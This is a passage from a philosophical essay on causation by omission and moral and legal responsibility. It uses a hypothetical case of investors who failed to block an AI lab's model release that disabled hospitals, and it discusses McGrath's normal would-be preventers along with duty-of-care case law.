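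Hall's distinction helps explain why people hesitate to call an investor's inaction a cause. The lab's engineers trained the model and put it online, and Fund A did nothing comparable. An investor whose money paid for the training did act, so a complaint about its funding is different from a complaint about its silence. But E's inaction is a cause in the same sense as A's, so Hall's distinction gives no reason to treat them differently.

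### What each view implies for the five parties

Suppose that Company C was the only possible supplier of the lab's computing and would have carried out its threat. Suppose also that the lab's owners would have accepted E's offer, and that the board would have ignored Saver D's letter. No director objected, so Fund B's director could not have blocked the release alone.

| View | Fund A, Company C and Billionaire E | Fund B and Saver D |
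|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Causes | Not causes |
| Beebee | Not causes, but their omissions explain the outage | Not causes, and no explanation either |
| Dowe | Quasi-causes | Not even quasi-causes |
| Moore | Not causes, but the outage depended on them | Not causes, and the outage did not depend on them |
| Hall | Causes by dependence, not by production | Not causes in either sense |

The five views label the parties differently but group them in the same way. Each puts A, the veto holder, with E, a billionaire who had no connection to the lab, because each groups the parties by dependence. Fund B also bears little responsibility under these views, although it had a director in the room. Switching to another theory of causation that leaves out norms therefore doesn't help someone who wants to hold A responsible but not E.

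### Blame without causation

If Beebee, Dowe or Moore is right, Fund A caused nothing. Many people assume that nobody can be responsible for a harm they didn't cause, which would mean the fund isn't responsible. Anyone who denies that omissions are causes but still wants to blame the fund needs a basis other than causation.

Moore bases blame for omissions on dependence. He argues that a person can deserve blame for a harm either because they caused it or because it depended on them, and that dependence is the weaker ground. This fits the common view that killing someone is worse than letting them die. It would also make the lab, which released the model, more blameworthy than Fund A, which let the lab release it.

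But dependence isn't always the weaker ground. Bernstein describes two levers, one that detonates a weapon and kills civilians if someone presses it, and one that does so unless someone presses it. A person who knowingly presses the first seems no worse than a person who knowingly leaves the second alone. Contracts can differ in the same way. One might require Fund A's signature before a release, and another might let the release go ahead unless the fund objects within ten days. If the fund wants the release, it will sign under the first contract and stay silent under the second. It would be strange if it deserved less blame under the second only because the clause was worded differently.

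Moore's ground for blame is also too broad on its own. The outage depended on E as well, so on that ground E would be partly to blame unless we add that E had no obligation to buy the lab.

### Sartorio's two buttons

Sartorio, who allows that omissions can be causes, separates responsibility from causation in a different way. She compares the case in which both workers fail to press their buttons with one in which a machine replaces the second worker. The machine is set to press the second button, but the button jams, and the first worker again keeps reading his magazine.

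1. In the original story, the first worker is responsible for the explosion.
2. In the version with the jammed button, his failure to press did not cause the explosion.
3. If it did not cause the explosion there, it did not cause it in the original story either.
4. Nothing else he did or failed to do caused the explosion.
5. So he is responsible for an explosion that he did not cause.

In support of the first step, Sartorio points out that if each worker's failure excused the other, two people would escape responsibility for a disaster that happened only because both behaved badly. A jammed button, by contrast, is a matter of luck, and it leaves the first worker responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself.

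The second step is the most open to dispute, because the original Halpern–Pearl definition counts the worker's failure as a cause. It lets us imagine that the jammed button had worked, in which case pressing the other one would have prevented the explosion. Sartorio thinks that once we may imagine obstacles away, there is no limit to how many we can remove. Suppose a man watches a child drown, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching her. His staying on the beach would count as a cause of her death, because it would have made a difference if there had been no sharks. The same would be true if a concrete wall, strong currents and explosives had also been in the way.

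She takes this further with an example in which she doesn't carry her umbrella to work in Wisconsin. Suppose that if she had carried it, a man called Larry would have flown to Argentina and watered her friend's plant. The plant would then have lived, so leaving the umbrella at home would be a cause of its death. Saver D's score of 1/2 came from the same kind of freedom.

The third step relies on the idea that a person and a machine can play the same causal role. If your rock and another rock hit a window at the same moment, it doesn't matter to whether your throw helped break the window if the other rock came from a person or a catapult. Sartorio adds that the main theories of causation treat the two button stories alike, even if they disagree about whether the worker's failure is a cause in both or in neither.

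Something about the buttons must have caused the explosion, and Sartorio thinks it was the workers' joint failure to press both at once. She compares this to someone who sits still at the end of a concert, so that his neighbor thinks him rude. His failure to clap caused that opinion, but his failure to move his left hand did not, since moving that hand alone would have changed nothing. In her view, each worker is responsible for the joint failure, which caused the explosion. She therefore rejects the rule that people are responsible only for what they cause, and proposes that they are responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it.

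### Two investors with a joint veto

Investors X and Y could block a release only if both objected, so the release didn't depend on either investor's silence alone. Moore's second ground therefore gives no reason to hold either of them responsible for the release, although each may deserve blame for a bad decision. This is a serious gap, because two investors could avoid responsibility by sharing a veto, even though either would have been responsible for not using it if they had held it alone.

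On Sartorio's account, the cause was the investors' failure to object together, and each is responsible for that failure. Halpern's revised definition gives a similar answer, but it treats the two silences together as the cause, whereas the failure to object together would also have occurred if only one investor had stayed silent.

Moore and Beebee can't adopt her solution as it stands, because a joint failure to object is still an omission, and they deny that omissions cause anything. But Moore could adapt it. The release depended on the joint failure, so he could hold each investor responsible for the release because each was responsible for that failure.

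Variations on the case are harder. Suppose Y did send an objection, but a computer fault destroyed it before it reached the lab. X's silence made no difference. Under Sartorio's reasoning about the jammed button, X would be responsible for not trying to stop the release, but not for the release itself. Suppose instead that Y stayed silent because the lab had hidden the failed safety test from Y alone. Y failed to act but did nothing wrong. Sartorio held both workers responsible because the explosion resulted entirely from bad behavior, and that isn't true here. X's responsibility for the release would then depend on what Y knew, which X may have had no way of finding out.

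Investors also usually have more time than the workers, who had two seconds and no way to contact each other. Suppose X had ten days and Y's phone number. If Y would have agreed to a joint objection had X called to propose one, the release depended on X's failure to call, and X can't use Y's silence as an excuse.

An investor also can't always escape responsibility by showing that it had lost the power to act. Bernstein discusses a variant of the drowning case in which the man on the beach had negligently released the sharks the day before. He couldn't save the child, but he is responsible for her death because of his earlier negligence. An investor that carelessly signed away its half of a joint veto in January is in a similar position when a dangerous release comes up in March.

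Sartorio's solution still depends on the parties having done something wrong. Any two strangers rich enough to buy the lab between them also jointly failed to buy it, and their failure passes the dependence test just as X and Y's does. She can hold the workers responsible because their job was to prevent accidents and they knew what they were supposed to do.

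## Counting only those who were supposed to act

Sartorio holds both workers responsible because preventing accidents was their job. McGrath goes further, arguing that jobs and promises help determine which omissions are causes. She wants a criterion that counts Barry's failure to water Alice's plant as a cause of its death but not Carlos's failure, and she rejects several before proposing her own.

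### The closest preventer

One way to separate the two men is to ask what would have saved the plant if anything had. Barry had said he would water it, so he was the person most likely to save it. On this filter, we consider the possible situations in which something prevents the harm and pick the one most like the actual world. An omission causes the harm if the omitted act is what prevents it in that situation.

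McGrath's main counterexample is Larry, a habitual liar who promises to water people's plants because he wants to see them die. Alice trusts him with her plant, he doesn't water it, and it dies. Larry's failure to water the plant is a cause of its death, but he was never going to water it. Alice's neighbor Andrew came closest to saving it, because he nearly walked past her window and would have broken in to water the drooping plant if he had seen it. The filter therefore doesn't count Larry's failure as a cause.

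It also counts some people as causes when it shouldn't. In another version, Alice means to ask Andrew for help before she goes on vacation but forgets. Andrew is completely reliable, so the closest situation in which the plant lives is one where she remembers to ask and he waters it. Alice's forgetting was a cause of the plant's death, but it seems wrong to say that Andrew's not watering it was also a cause, since nobody had asked him to.

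The filter gives even worse results for investors. Suppose two funds each hold a veto over a lab's releases. The first has refused consent three times and came close to refusing again. The second has approved every release since it invested and would have approved this one whatever the safety test showed. If anything had stopped the release, it would have been the first fund's veto. The filter therefore counts only the first fund's failure to object as a cause, which means an investor could avoid being counted as a cause by making it unthinkable that it would ever object.

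### Omissions as close possibilities

Bernstein's *Omissions as Possibilities* uses closeness more cautiously. In her example, an airline technician has a snack instead of doing a safety check, and the plane crashes. She takes his omission to have three parts: what he actually did, the check he does in a similar possible situation, and the resemblance between the two. Barack Obama didn't check the plane either, but to do so he would have had to know that it needed checking, know how to do it and be nearby. Abraham Lincoln would also have had to come back to life. In ordinary contexts, Bernstein doesn't count either president's inaction as an omission.

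She calls the technician's omission "causally salient" rather than a cause of the crash, because a check that happens only in a possible situation can't affect an actual plane. She accepts that salience has no sharp boundary. An aviation hobbyist who was near the plane and knew the procedure falls somewhere between the technician and Obama.

Bernstein also accepts that closeness can't determine who is responsible. Suppose a racist who knows the Heimlich maneuver lets someone choke to death because of the victim's race. Given his character, his helping was a more remote possibility than help from a merely negligent bystander, but he is no less responsible. She answers that in an emergency we should look at what the person was able to do at that moment and ignore what they were disposed to do. For slower failures she looks further back, so if a drug company habitually skips trials and patients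 die, it is responsible because it failed to break the habit.

The fund that approves everything also had years to change its habits. But it may have been as unlikely to reform as to refuse consent, in which case its reform was a remote possibility too. Bernstein could still hold the fund responsible for being the kind of fund it is, but that would single it out for something it should have done rather than something it nearly did.

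Judging by closeness can also count people as causes who seem irrelevant. In one of Bernstein's cases, Billy considers pouring salt into Suzy's drink as a mean joke but decides against it. He doesn't know that she will die within five minutes unless she gets electrolytes. The prank was a close possibility, but Billy isn't responsible for her death. Similarly, Billionaire E might have come within a day of buying the lab for its office building and shutting the lab down. That would hardly make E's inaction more of a cause of the hospital outage.

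In one example, a neighbor promises to water a plant, while a nosy neighbor walks past every day and sees it wilting. Either could easily have watered it, but many people hold only the first responsible. Beebee objects that norms alone explain such judgments. Bernstein replies that the possibilities in which each neighbor waters the plant are equally close to what happened, so a norm can settle who was obliged to act. Closeness alone therefore can't distinguish a fund with a veto from an engineer who could have deleted the model, if both could easily have stopped the release.

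### The right level of detail

Dowe also avoids norms, proposing that the plant died because nobody watered it. He ranks the plant's properties by how specific they are, from "not watered by the gardener while humming" through "not watered by the gardener" to "not watered by anyone", and looks for the one that fits the death. The method works well for ordinary properties. If a bird trained to peck at blue things pecks at a turquoise one, it does so because the thing is blue, not because it is turquoise.

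Bernstein argues that negative properties can't be ranked this way. Turquoise is a specific way of being blue. Everything turquoise is blue, turquoise things resemble each other more than blue things in general do, and nothing can be both turquoise and aqua in the same place. But something that isn't turquoise may still be blue, two things that aren't turquoise needn't look alike, and a lemon is both not turquoise and not aqua. Reversing the ranking, so that "not blue" is the more specific property, doesn't help, because the number 17 isn't blue either, and being a number has nothing to do with color.

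Even if the ranking worked, the cause it identified would be a property of the plant, its not receiving water. Similarly, when someone chokes to death in front of a bystander who knows the Heimlich maneuver, the cause would be the lack of pressure on the victim's airway. The method would identify no cause outside the victim, so we couldn't use it to determine whether the bystander caused the death.

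### Moral duties and reasonable expectations

Larry ought to have watered the plant and Andrew had no such duty, so McGrath considers counting an omission as a cause only if the person morally ought to have prevented the harm. But if Kathy arrives late because her alarm clock didn't ring, the clock's failure to ring is a cause, even though clocks have no moral duties. The test can also fail for people. If a hit man doesn't shoot Mr. Big, who then boards a plane, the hit man's not shooting is a cause of the boarding, although he had no moral duty to shoot.

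McGrath rejects the suggestion that Barry's failure and the clock's are both causes because both are surprising. On that view, an omission is a cause if it was reasonable to expect the omitted act to prevent the harm. In a new case, Larry creates misleading evidence that Iris, who is innocent, will water Alice's plant. The evidence makes it more reasonable to expect Iris to water the plant than Larry, but his failure is still a cause and hers isn't. The evidence available at the time affects what it is reasonable to expect, but not what caused the plant to die.

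An investor could use the same trick. If Fund A told reporters that Company C was about to cut off the lab's computing, people might reasonably expect C to stop the release. But the rumor wouldn't make C's inaction a cause of the outage, and A's silence would be no less a cause than it was before.

### Normal would-be preventers

McGrath concludes that she needs a norm that is broader than morality and doesn't shift with the evidence. She finds it in the everyday idea of what is supposed to happen. People are supposed to keep their promises, alarm clocks to ring at the set time, hearts to pump blood, and rain to come in April. She calls these things "normal", even if they don't usually happen. Her proposal, best known from a paper she published in 2005, is that an omission causes a harm if and only if:

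1. The omission and the harm both occurred.
2. The omitted act would have prevented the harm.
3. By some standard actually in force, if something had prevented the harm, it would have been normal for that act to be what prevented it.

An act that passes this test is called a normal would-be preventer. Barry's watering the plant passes because he promised to do it, so his failure to water it counts as a cause. Carlos's watering it doesn't pass, because he wasn't supposed to do it by any standard. Alice's forgetting to arrange for the plant's care also counts as a cause, because owners are supposed to have their houseplants watered, even though it isn't immoral not to. Andrew's inaction doesn't count, because nobody asked him to act.

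On McGrath's proposal, an omission needs to violate only one standard to count as a cause. Not watering the plant was normal by the standard of Larry's own habits, but he had promised to water it, so his failure is a cause. This solves the problem of the fund that approves everything. If the fund had agreed to block models that failed their safety tests, it couldn't defend itself by saying that it always approves them or that no investor in the industry ever objects. A custom can make an omission a cause, but it can't prevent an omission from being a cause if the omission violates some other standard.

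McGrath also lets an omission cause a harm indirectly, by causing an earlier event that leads to it. Suppose a bug feeds on Alice's plant and dies when the plant does. Barry never promised to keep the bug alive, so watering the plant wasn't the normal way to save it. But his failure to water the plant caused the plant's death, which caused the bug's. This extension tends to matter for investors, because their duties concern a decision rather than the damage that follows. Fund A may have had a duty about releases and none about hospitals, but if its inaction caused the release, it also caused the outage that the release led to.

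Others had already linked omissions to norms. Thomson (2003), in *Causation*, is the earliest of the norm-based approaches that Vaassen lists. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, treats omissions as states of affairs rather than events. The legal scholar Tony Honoré went further in 1999 and made the norm part of what "omit" means. Fearnley (2023), in *What Would Have Been and What Should Have Been*, quotes his view that "to omit implies one ought to have done what was not done". On this definition, Carlos didn't omit to water the plant, because he had no obligation to water it.

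### Usual practice, duty and function

A statistical norm comes from what usually happens. In one of McGrath's cases, Alan waters a plant in a nearby forest every week. One week he forgets, no rain falls, and the plant dies. Alan had no obligation to water it, but his routine set a norm, so his failure to water it was a cause of its death. McGrath thinks even an accidental pattern can set a norm. If Kathy happens always to have quarters in her pocket, then having none is abnormal.

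So an investor could create a standard by volunteering. Suppose a fund with no duty to review releases objected after every failed test for five years. The first time it stayed silent after a failed test, its silence would be a cause of any harm that followed. A fund that had never looked at the tests would not be a cause unless some other standard applied to it. This seems hard on the conscientious fund, though other people may have relied on its objections and dropped their own checks. The fund may still deserve little blame for the lapse, which is consistent with McGrath's proposal.

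Prescriptive norms say what ought to happen, whether or not it usually does. They can come from morality, law, contracts or manners. Vaassen gives the example of a man who causes shock by not wearing a yarmulke in a synagogue. Prescriptive and statistical norms often conflict. Fearnley imagines a forgetful person who promises to meet a friend at the airport and turns up two hours late. She is often late, but her promise required her to be on time, so her failure to be there caused the friend's annoyance.

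Functional norms come from what something is for. An unreliable alarm clock is still supposed to ring on time, and tadpoles are supposed to become frogs, even though most get eaten first. Vaassen notes that functional norms could be classed as prescriptive and that the label doesn't matter much. But the distinction is useful for investors because a right can have a purpose without anyone having a duty to use it. A contract might let Fund A refuse consent to a release without requiring it to. Refusal is still the normal way to stop an unsafe release if the founders created that right to keep unsafe models off the market, but it may not be if they created it to protect the fund's money.

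Standards can also conflict when both are prescriptive. In one of McGrath's examples, a customer asks a bank teller for the combination of the safe, and the teller answers truthfully. The answer meets the standards of question and answer but violates the bank's. Similarly, a fund might owe its clients the highest return it can get and also owe the lab's founders a careful review of each release. If it stays silent to protect the return, it fulfills the first duty, but its silence is still a cause of the harm because it breaches the second.

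### The five parties

Suppose the lab's founders gave Fund A its veto so that someone outside the company could stop unsafe releases. As before, Company C was the lab's only possible supplier, the owners would have sold to Billionaire E, the board would have ignored Saver D's letter, and no director objected. Real investors' duties depend on the law and what they signed, so the entries for standards are only illustrations.

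| Party | Did the outage depend on its omission? | Standard that made its act the normal way to prevent the outage | Cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | Yes | The purpose of the veto | Yes |
| Fund B | No | Perhaps a custom of advising its director | No |
| Company C | Yes | None | No |
| Saver D | No | None | No |
| Billionaire E | Yes | None | No |

On this view, Fund A and Billionaire E get different answers, whereas Lewis, Beebee, Dowe, Moore and Hall all treat them alike. Company C's answer could easily change with the terms of its contract, but its 15% of the shares makes no difference. A supplier isn't normally supposed to police its customers, but if C's contract made computing conditional on the lab passing safety tests, C's failure to threaten the lab would be a cause.

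Under McGrath's proposal, Fund B is not a cause because the proposal is limited to harms that depend on the omission, and Fund B's director could not have blocked the release alone. But the seven directors' joint failure to vote the release down was a cause, because the release depended on it and stopping dangerous releases is part of a board's job. On Sartorio's approach, individual directors can then be responsible for their part in that failure. Whether that responsibility extends to Fund B depends on what it was supposed to tell its director.

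Billionaire E is off the list, but E's not calling might still be a cause if E had known about the failed test and could have stopped the release with one phone call. Bernstein describes an on-call surgeon who stands idle in the operating room while a patient dies, and an off-duty surgeon, waiting for a ride home, who also does nothing because he prefers to check Facebook. Bernstein holds both responsible, because in an emergency it matters little who was on call. McGrath can agree, since morality sets a standard of rescue even for people off duty.

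Buying a company is much more to ask of someone than making a phone call. But some people think morality requires the very rich to spend most of their money preventing disasters. If they are right, E's failure to buy the lab was a cause of the outage. On McGrath's proposal, people who disagree about what billionaires owe to strangers will also disagree about what caused the outage, even if they agree about everything that happened.

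### Good omissions and bad customs

The proposal works less well when the outcome is good. Fearnley imagines a president whose advisers urge her to launch a nuclear attack during a war. She refuses, and the 50 million people in the target country remain unharmed. Their survival depended on her not attacking, but no standard makes a nuclear attack the normal way to prevent it. So on McGrath's proposal her omission isn't a cause, though it would be reasonable to ask her why she held back. Sartorio raised a similar objection in 2007.

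McGrath could reply that the president also acted when she considered the plan and rejected it. Her decision was an event, so it can be a cause without meeting the conditions for omissions. On the same reasoning, a fund could take credit for rejecting a plan to fire the lab's safety team. A fund that never thought of the plan couldn't take credit this way, but it has little claim to credit anyway.

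Fearnley's other objection concerns bad customs. Tamsin and Bill live together and give a dinner party, and a guest embarrasses them by remarking on the dust. If the custom is that women do the housework, Tamsin's failure to dust was a cause of their embarrassment and Bill's wasn't, which seems wrong. McGrath can reply that Bill's failure was a cause too, because violating one standard is enough and people who share a house should share the cleaning. But she can't use a fair standard to exclude someone whom only an unfair custom picks out. If the other investors always left safety questions to the one woman among them, that custom would be enough to make her silence a cause. The custom gives no reason to blame her, and it is a poor reason even to count her silence as a cause.

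### Two revolvers

Many philosophers summarize the norm-based view as the claim that only abnormal omissions are causes. Henne and colleagues treat this claim as a consequence of McGrath's proposal. Vaassen shows that the two differ, because the summary requires the omission itself to be abnormal, while McGrath requires that the omitted act would have been a normal way to prevent the harm. Vaassen tests both on two kinds of revolver.

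In a single-action revolver, the shooter cocks the hammer by hand, and pulling the trigger then moves away the sear, the catch that holds the hammer back, as in Schaffer's example. The sear's not blocking the hammer is a cause of the shot, but it isn't abnormal. Most guns are uncocked most of the time, with the sear blocking nothing, and the sear is supposed to let go once someone pulls the trigger. The simpler claim is therefore false. McGrath's proposal gives the right answer, because if a cocked gun doesn't fire, the normal reason is that nobody has pulled the trigger and the sear is still holding the hammer.

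In a double-action revolver, one pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it. The sear could prevent the shot only by jamming after the pull, and a jam isn't a normal way to prevent anything. McGrath's proposal therefore implies that the shot isn't caused by the sear not blocking the hammer, though it plainly is. Her defenders might say that a jammed sear is at least the most normal way for the gun to fail. Vaassen replies that whether it is the most normal way depends on how reliable the other parts are. Even if every other part failed half the time and the sear almost never did, the sear's letting go of the hammer would still cause the shot.

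Organizations can work like either gun. Suppose a manager at the lab holds back every model until Fund A consents. The fund consents, and she lifts the hold, as she should. Her not holding the model back was an entirely normal step between the consent and the outage, as in the single-action revolver. If software instead started the release and canceled the hold with a single click, the hold could have stopped the release only by malfunctioning, so this would be a double-action case.

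Both gun examples show that an omission can be a cause even when everything works as it should. Neither excuses Fund A, because neither involves someone who failed to do what they were supposed to do and still wasn't a cause. But the examples weaken the argument for leaving out Billionaire E, since the lack of a norm calling for E to act isn't enough to rule E out as a cause.

E still differs from the sear, because the trigger fires the gun by moving the sear out of the way, and nobody moved E. If the lab had paid E to drop a bid, E's not buying the lab would have been part of how the lab got its model released, and it would make sense to count it. The lab might also have bought back Fund A's veto in January so that it could release the model in March. The missing veto would then be a cause of the outage, though by March the fund was no longer supposed to do anything. Extending McGrath's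 proposal to include absences that someone creates by removing an obstacle would handle both revolvers and still leave out E as originally described.

### Can a natural relation depend on promises?

Anyone who thinks causation is part of nature, like gravity, will object that a promise can't affect what kills a plant. Much of the literature avoids this problem by using a concept of causation that *Causal selection and egalitarianism* calls "egalitarian", under which everything an effect depends on is equally a cause.

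McGrath replies that standards needn't come from people. A lack of rain could kill plants in a world without people, because the usual weather sets the standard. Biology also has standards, since a peacock's tail is supposed to attract a mate. This answers only part of the objection, because the case that needed explaining was Barry's, and his promise does come from people. Fearnley agrees that some norms are independent of anyone's mind and that a theory could use only those. But she thinks a theory that uses every kind of norm is better, partly because it fits more of our ordinary judgments.

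McGrath also considers the complaint that her idea of the normal is "too vague, or flabby" for a theory of causation. She compares it to correctness, which applies to chess moves, beliefs and ways of beating eggs, with different rules for each. But one of her examples suggests that the complaint is partly right. A child, Theodora, believes that Big Bird hasn't wandered into her yard, and his not wandering in is a cause of her belief. Since nobody expects Big Bird to visit, McGrath appeals to the standard that beliefs are supposed to be true. If a standard can be found that easily, one could probably be found for Billionaire E too. Anyone who calls an investor's silence a cause should therefore have to name the standard and show that it was in force before the harm.

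Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, has a better reply to the main objection. We can already describe the natural relation by saying that one thing depended on another, so "cause" would add nothing if it meant the same. The word is useful because it picks out some of the many things an outcome depended on, and norms guide the choice. Using "cause" this way loses no facts about the world, since we can still say that the outage depended on E's inaction.

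This also answers Lewis's story about Apollo, in which the gods' interest in a man's death couldn't make his birth a cause of it. On Bebb's view, neither the gods' interest nor Barry's promise changes what depends on what, and the promise affects only which dependences we call causes.

Lewis could accept all of these facts, so the dispute is narrow. He would say that "E's inaction caused the outage" is true but misleading, and McGrath would say that it is false. Even if causation turned out not to depend on norms, her proposal would still describe when people are willing to call an omission a cause. An investigator deciding which investors to name in a report could therefore use it whichever view is right.

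### Duty, causation and blame

The other objection is that the proposal makes causation useless for explaining blame. We wanted to say that Fund A is to blame for the outage, and E isn't, because A's silence was a cause and E's wasn't. But if A's silence was a cause only because A was supposed to act, this explanation seems circular, since it already assumes that A was to blame.

Fearnley answers a more general version of this worry by distinguishing between breaking a norm and being responsible for the result. Suppose a friend promises to feed your fish while you are away, but you mistakenly tell her that your trip is in late March when it is in early March, and the fish die. Fearnley holds that the friend broke a norm by not keeping her promise, so her omission can be a cause, but that she isn't responsible for the deaths. One might object that she never promised to feed the fish in early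 March, so Fund A gives a clearer example. If the fund had agreed to block any model that failed its safety test, but the lab hid the failure, the fund would have broken its agreement without being to blame for the outage.

To decide who is a cause, we need to know what each party was supposed to do. Blame also depends on what the party knew and what else it could have done, so we can decide who is a cause before deciding who is to blame.

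The harm must also depend on the omission. Suppose Saver D had promised other small shareholders to write to the board, but didn't. D can be blamed for breaking the promise, but the board would have ignored the letter, so D's failure wasn't a cause of the outage. Fund A also broke an agreement, and the outage depended on that breach. So the hospitals can complain to A about the outage, while D owes an apology only to the other shareholders.

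It would be circular to argue that a fund had a duty to object because its silence caused the harm. On McGrath's proposal, the silence counts as a cause only if some standard already called for an objection. Evidence for that standard has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract, a law or the fund's own past practice.

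## Establishing which duties an investor had

To call Fund A's silence a cause of the hospital outage, an investigator has to name a standard that was in force before the release and made refusing consent the normal way to stop it. The best candidate is usually a role duty, which is a duty to act that comes with a position. Directors have role duties, and so does an engineer who must approve a safety test. Billionaire E is rich enough to buy a lab but has no role duty, because wealth is not a position.

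### Where role duties come from

| Source | Who may have a duty | To whom they owe it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute and fiduciary law | Directors and fund managers | The company, or the fund's clients | Whether the investor itself holds the position |
| Company charter | Anyone with a special power under it | Usually the company and its shareholders | What the power is for |
| Investors' agreement | The investors who signed it | The other parties | Whether the investor "may" or "must" refuse consent |
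| Published safety policy | Whoever has to approve a release | Usually the company | Whether the investor accepted the task |
| International standard | Businesses, including institutional investors | The people their business affects | Whether the investor had influence it could use |

A fiduciary duty requires someone who manages things for others to put their interests first. A lab's directors owe this duty to the lab, so the director Fund B chose must do what is best for the lab even if Fund B would prefer something else. Fund B doesn't take on the duty by choosing the director. Shareholders can generally vote as they please, although a controlling shareholder may owe duties to the others. Fund A's managers also have a fiduciary duty, but they owe it to the fund's clients.

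Charters and investors' agreements create powers more often than duties. Fund A's silence is a breach only if the agreement requires it to refuse consent, for instance to any model that has failed its safety test. But on McGrath's proposal, the purpose of a veto can be enough to make the failure to use it a cause, so the investigator should also look for evidence of that purpose, including letters from the time of signing.

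A lab's safety policy may name the person or committee that must approve each release, but it can't impose a duty on an outsider who hasn't agreed to it. If the policy named Billionaire E as the approver of every model, and E had never accepted that role, E would be no more responsible than before. Labs also revise their policies, so the relevant version is the one in force when the investor could have acted.

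None of these duties has to be owed to the hospitals. Barry made his promise to Alice, not to her plant, but breaking it still made him a cause of the plant's death. *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester, 2017) discusses a similar case, the old English case of Pittwood. A railway hired Pittwood to keep a crossing gate shut when trains were passing. He went to lunch and left it open, a train hit a hay cart, and a passenger died. His contract was with the railway, but the court still convicted him of manslaughter.

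Who owed a duty to whom matters much more when victims seek compensation. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), decided by the UK Supreme Court, Martin Kendall's car had skidded on black ice into a ditch. Police officers put out a "slow" sign and swept up the debris, then removed the sign and left before anyone had treated the ice. About twenty minutes later, another car skidded there and hit Malcolm Tindall's, killing both drivers. The court called the officers' failure a "serious dereliction of their public duty" but rejected the claim by Tindall's widow because their duty to the public was not a duty of care to him.

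The officers' job was to protect drivers, so on McGrath's proposal their failure to close the road was a cause of the collision if closing it would have prevented the crash. Similarly, Fund A's silence could be a cause of the outage even if the hospitals had no right to sue the fund.

### Courts begin with the duty

In a negligence case, a claimant must usually show that the defendant owed a duty of care, then that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. An omission must pass all of these tests, so first asking whether the harm depended on it would identify the same people. But starting with duty saves work, because nobody has to find out whether the lab's owners would have sold to E.

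It also means courts seldom have to decide whether a stranger's inaction was a cause. A claim against E would fail at the first step because E had no duty. Lewis could therefore accept every such judgment and still maintain that E was a cause.

The general rule is that people must take care not to make others worse off, but needn't protect them from dangers that someone else created. Abraham and Kendrick, in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, give the standard contrast: a driver must brake for a pedestrian in the street, while a bystander has no duty to rescue him. In *Tindall* the court used a summary of the exceptions by two legal scholars, Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel. Someone may have a duty to protect another person if they:

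1. took on responsibility for protecting that person;
2. did something that stopped someone else from protecting them;
3. had a special level of control over the danger; or
4. have a status that creates the obligation.

Fund A might come under the first exception if it had told the hospitals it would block unsafe models, and perhaps under the third because of its veto. E comes under none of them.

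The second exception could apply to an investor with no veto. Kendall had been waving at passing cars before the police arrived, and would have continued if they hadn't come. The UK Supreme Court accepted that people can be liable for deterring another rescuer, but only if they knew, or should have known, that they were doing so. The officers had no reason to think Kendall was anything but an injured driver, so the claim failed on this ground too. If a fund tells a lab's other investors that it reads every safety report, they may stop reading the reports themselves. If the fund then stops without telling anyone, it leaves the lab with less oversight than if it had said nothing, and it should know that.

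Courts also look at a defendant's conduct as a whole. If a driver parks on a hill without applying the handbrake, the *Tindall* judges regard the resulting damage as harm done by driving, even though the driver omitted something, because it wouldn't have happened if the driver had stayed at home. Abraham and Kendrick argue that many supposed failures to act are ordinary careless conduct of this kind. An investor's silence could also be such conduct if its money paid for the model. The question would then be whether the lab could have built the model without that money.

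Criminal courts also require a duty. Babcock's *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability* finds that American courts base such duties on contracts, family ties, voluntarily taking on someone's care, creating a danger, owning land, and having charge of other people. Closeness alone isn't enough. In a 1907 Michigan case, a married man failed to get help for his mistress after she took morphine, and the court held that he had no more duty to her than to a male drinking companion. A supplier may likewise work with a lab every day without having any duty to supervise its releases.

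### Does the duty help make the omission a cause?

Simester thinks that omissions can be causes, but in a different way from acts. An act such as firing a gun starts a physical chain that a forensic scientist could trace to the victim's death. An omission isn't a link in such a chain, but Simester counts it as a cause when the missing act would have broken the chain that actually led to the harm. For example, if Diana doesn't throw Victor a rope and he drowns, she contributes to his death by not interrupting the process that killed him.

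This test differs slightly from asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. In one of Simester's examples, someone neglects to fill a desert traveler's water bottles. The traveler turns back and dies of thirst, but with full bottles he would have gone on and died in a sandstorm the next day. The omission is still a cause, because water would have prevented the thirst that killed him. Simester contrasts this with a father who doesn't get treatment for a child with smallpox. If treatment would only have given the child one more day before the same disease killed him, the father's omission was not a cause. So if Fund A's refusal would only have delayed the same release, and therefore the outage, by a day, its silence wouldn't be a cause of the outage.

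The number of people who could have broken the chain is still enormous. Simester admits in a footnote that everyone constantly fails to interrupt causal chains, and that only a duty to intervene keeps the number of responsible people small.

Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, objects that a duty can't determine which omissions are causes in a theory of physical causes. Stark has a duty to feed his cat, but that duty doesn't change anything in the physical world, so it can't contribute physically to the cat's malnutrition if he forgets. It may simply be a reason to hold him responsible. In a well-known argument, Honoré and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart say that "lack of water" won't satisfy us as an explanation of why some flowers died when we know that a gardener had agreed to look after them. Stark replies that this reflects whom we hold responsible, or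 what we want explained, and neither has to be a matter of causation.

He does accept Schaffer's argument that some absences are causes, since a theory on which shootings don't cause death would be useless to criminal lawyers. But if absences are part of killings as ordinary as shootings, Simester can't treat them as a separate category outside the physical chain. Stark's criticism seems right, though it does little to undermine McGrath's view, because McGrath never claimed that Barry's promise had physical effects.

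Simester and Stark also disagree about whether one person's omission can excuse another person. Simester says it can't, because "one cannot break causal chains by failing to break them". If a doctor forgets to give a poisoned patient the antidote, both the poisoner and the doctor caused the death. Stark imagines a doctor who deliberately leaves an infected knife wound untreated because the patient is his sworn enemy. Even if the attacker caused the death, Stark thinks a court could still consider whether it is fair to hold the attacker responsible. German criminal law already treats causation and responsibility as separate questions.

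The lab couldn't use Stark's argument to shift responsibility to Fund A, because the fund's silence came before the release and so didn't intervene between it and the outage. The fund is more likely to argue the reverse, that the lab's later decision relieves the fund of responsibility. English criminal courts often hold that a free, deliberate and informed act by one person cuts off another's responsibility for what follows. But although the lab released the model deliberately, it did not deliberately disable a hospital network.

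The argument is even weaker if the fund had a duty to prevent that decision. Babcock discusses James and Jennifer Crumbley, whose son carried out a school shooting in Michigan. They had failed to secure the gun or get him help, and in 2024 they became the first parents in the United States convicted over a school shooting.

### Breaking an unrelated duty

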